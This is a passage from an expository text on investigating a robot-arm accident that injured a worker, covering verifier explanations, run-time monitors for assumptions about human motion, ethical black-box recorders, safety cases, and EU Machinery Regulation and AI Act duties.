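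To explain the forecast for the injured worker, the inspector would first have to turn it into a yes-or-no statement, such as "the elbow stays at least 20 centimetres from the robot arm's path". Suppose the verifier finds that the last ten wrist positions are enough to determine the answer. The inspector then knows that no shoulder movement within the range checked could have changed that answer. The inspector would still have to check the recording to find out whether the worker's shoulders gave any warning.

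A decision can have several minimal explanations, and a manufacturer could present the most flattering one. The inspector should therefore also ask for contrastive examples, which are sets of inputs that could have changed the output if they had been altered. Time is less of a problem after an accident than during operation. With 1,950 inputs and the competition's limit of 116 seconds per query, releasing inputs one by one would take up to 63 hours. The greater difficulty is that verifiers may be unable to settle queries about a motion predictor at all.

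### Monitors for assumptions about people

An explanation concerns the network, but the failed assumption may concern the worker. If engineers write an assumption in temporal logic, a run-time monitor can check it automatically against the stream of measurements. The speed limit for the body becomes

□(v ≤ 2),

where v is the speed of the elbow in metres per second and the square means "always".

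With 25 images a second, the monitor can calculate an average speed for every 40 milliseconds. If each position may be off by 1 centimetre, the distance between two of them may be off by 2 centimetres and the speed by 0.5 metres per second. The monitor therefore needs three possible verdicts:

| Interval (ms) | Measured distance (cm) | Measured speed (m/s) | Possible speed (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
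| 0–40 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | Within the limit |
| 40–80 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.25–2.25 | Undecided |
| 80–120 | 11 | 2.75 | 2.25–3.25 | Violated |

After the third interval, nothing later in the run can make the formula true. The robot can then brake, but the warning comes late. If the arm's computer needs another 66 milliseconds to process the image, an elbow moving at 3 metres per second may have travelled 32 centimetres since the violation began, 11 centimetres more than the assumption allows.

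A violation shows the inspector which assumption failed and when, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, since the manufacturer chose the limit and people sometimes exceed it. If the injured worker's elbow never moved faster than the limit of 1.8 metres per second, the inspector has to look for another explanation for the accident.

The explanation here is that workers had begun to abandon reaches more often. No formula about a single movement can detect this change, so a monitor would have to compare the share of abandoned reaches with the share in the calibration recordings.

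### A flight recorder for robots

Monitors and explanations are of little use to an inspector if nobody kept the data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka with proposing an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store the robot's internal states as well as its movements, so that an investigator could find out why it made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder. The standard covers sensor data, motor data and control decisions, and is meant for investigating both accidents and near misses.

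For the arm at the bench, a useful record would contain at least:

- the camera images or the poses estimated from them, with their uncertainties;
- every forecast and its spheres, and whether the software was reusing an old forecast;
- the verdicts of the monitors and the shield;
- the motion the shield approved and the motion the arm carried out;
- the versions of the network and the calibration thresholds, and the arm's speed setting;
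- a time stamp from a common clock for every entry.

An investigator who has the stored inputs and the same version of the network can rerun the forecast and apply the methods for finding explanations. If the network draws random samples, the record must also include the random numbers.

Forecasts take up little storage space. If each sphere needs four numbers of four bytes each, storing 130 spheres per forecast at 25 forecasts a second takes 187 megabytes an hour, or about 374 gigabytes for a working year of 2,000 hours. Video needs far more space and puts workers under constant surveillance, so the factory has to decide how long to keep it and who may watch it.

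*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries, as those in aircraft and cars do. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may hold only 30 seconds. A recording of either length would capture the moment the arm broke the worker's elbow, but not the months in which workers became more likely to pull back. The factory would also need a small permanent log, such as daily counts of abandoned reaches and of joints that left their spheres.

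### Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. For the arm, the main claim might be that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the limit for performance level d. A much shortened version could look like this:

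| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it can touch anything inside the spheres | Proof about the shield | The brakes and motors perform as specified |
| No forecast moves a joint further than a body could move | Proof about the network | Inputs stay within the range checked |
| Joints rarely leave their spheres | Coverage test on recorded workers | Workers respond to the arm as they did in the recordings |
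| A joint outside its sphere rarely leads to contact | Simulation | Workers are in the arm's path for no more than 2.3 minutes an hour |

The network proof rules out only one gross error, including for inputs that the recordings don't contain. The main claim depends much more on the coverage test, which relies on an assumption about human behaviour that no proof in the table supports.

After the injury, the inspector can compare each row with the recorder's data. If the arm braked as specified and the forecast was physically possible, but the elbow left its sphere, that single miss is weak evidence against the third claim, which allows for rare misses. If the log also shows that workers now abandon 20% of their reaches instead of 1%, the row's assumption about abandoned reaches has failed.

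The safety case also helps to establish who is responsible for the failure. If it states the maximum arm speed for which the recordings are valid, the factory ignored that limit. If it doesn't mention arm speed, the manufacturer left out an assumption on which the coverage test depended. Since manufacturers usually write their own safety cases, an independent reviewer should look specifically for missing assumptions.

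### Can inspectors read a proof?

In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a position paper from the University of Southampton, Salehi Fathabadi (2025) objects that almost nobody except specialists can understand formal proofs. A railway operator can't read temporal logic, and a regulatory inspector struggles with the output of a theorem prover. Operators who don't understand why a verified system acts as it does may override it and make it less safe.

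The paper proposes translating proofs automatically into evidence suited to each audience, and verifying properties such as predictability and explainability alongside safety. It contains no experiment and lists testing these ideas as future work. It cites a survey in which only 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI, but that figure concerns AI in general and doesn't show whether unreadable proofs cause the discomfort.

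The objection is right about the proofs themselves, but an inspector may not need to read them, because Isabelle or a second verifier can check them. The inspector does have to understand the statement that was proved and its assumptions. An assumption such as "No part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second" is easy to understand, and someone who knows the bench may be more likely than a mathematician to notice that it is false.

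A plain translation could still mislead if it left out an assumption, or if readers took "proved safe" to cover more than the proof does. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, making a model easier to read did not help people notice its errors. Researchers could test this directly by giving inspectors safety cases that contain a false assumption, in different formats, and counting how many inspectors find it.

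### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robot arms but excludes motor vehicles, so driver-monitoring networks in cars fall under other rules. Several of its requirements would help the inspector at the bench:

- errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations;
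- the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration;
- a log of the versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

If the arm's speed is part of its configuration, the second requirement means that doubling it should leave a trace.

Further duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space and record data on their software's safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep these data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". Because this requirement concerns planned actions, a display showing the arm's next movement might satisfy it without a formal explanation of the network.

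According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, as well as machinery with such systems built in. It is unclear whether this includes a network like the one at the bench, whose weights are fixed after training. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the regulation depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. That reading could include fixed networks, but a company's interpretation does not bind the authorities.

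If a fixed network doesn't count as self-evolving, the regulation's duty to record safety-related decisions doesn't apply, and the forecast that missed the injured worker's elbow may be lost. Even if the duty applies, the records may be used only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The regulation gives the worker no right to see them.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and robustness. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most of the act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July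 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The same date now applies to high-risk AI in products that remain directly under the act. The deadline for high-risk uses listed separately, such as certain biometric systems, is 2 December 2027. The added machinery requirements must reflect the act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a machinery manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

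The amendments also clarify which AI systems count as safety components. A system used only to improve performance or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. Faroni and colleagues' network, which helps a robot choose the next box, would probably not count because a separate safety system limits the harm from a bad choice. The shield in the 2026 pipeline relies on the motion predictor's spheres, so that predictor probably would. But a safety component is high-risk under the act only if an outside body must assess the product, so the uncertainty about fixed networks also affects these duties.

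Both laws specify what a manufacturer must achieve and document, but neither requires a formal proof. They leave the choice of method largely to standards and the manufacturer. A proof about the shield could support the claim that logic errors don't lead to hazardous situations, but so could other evidence.

The Machinery Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the arm's design, but a factory can take on the manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification". Doubling the speed would count only if the manufacturer had not foreseen it, it created a new hazard or increased an existing risk, and it required certain additional protective measures. If the instructions allowed the higher speed, the manufacturer would remain responsible for showing that the arm was safe at that speed. Compensation for the worker's broken elbow depends separately on liability and insurance law.
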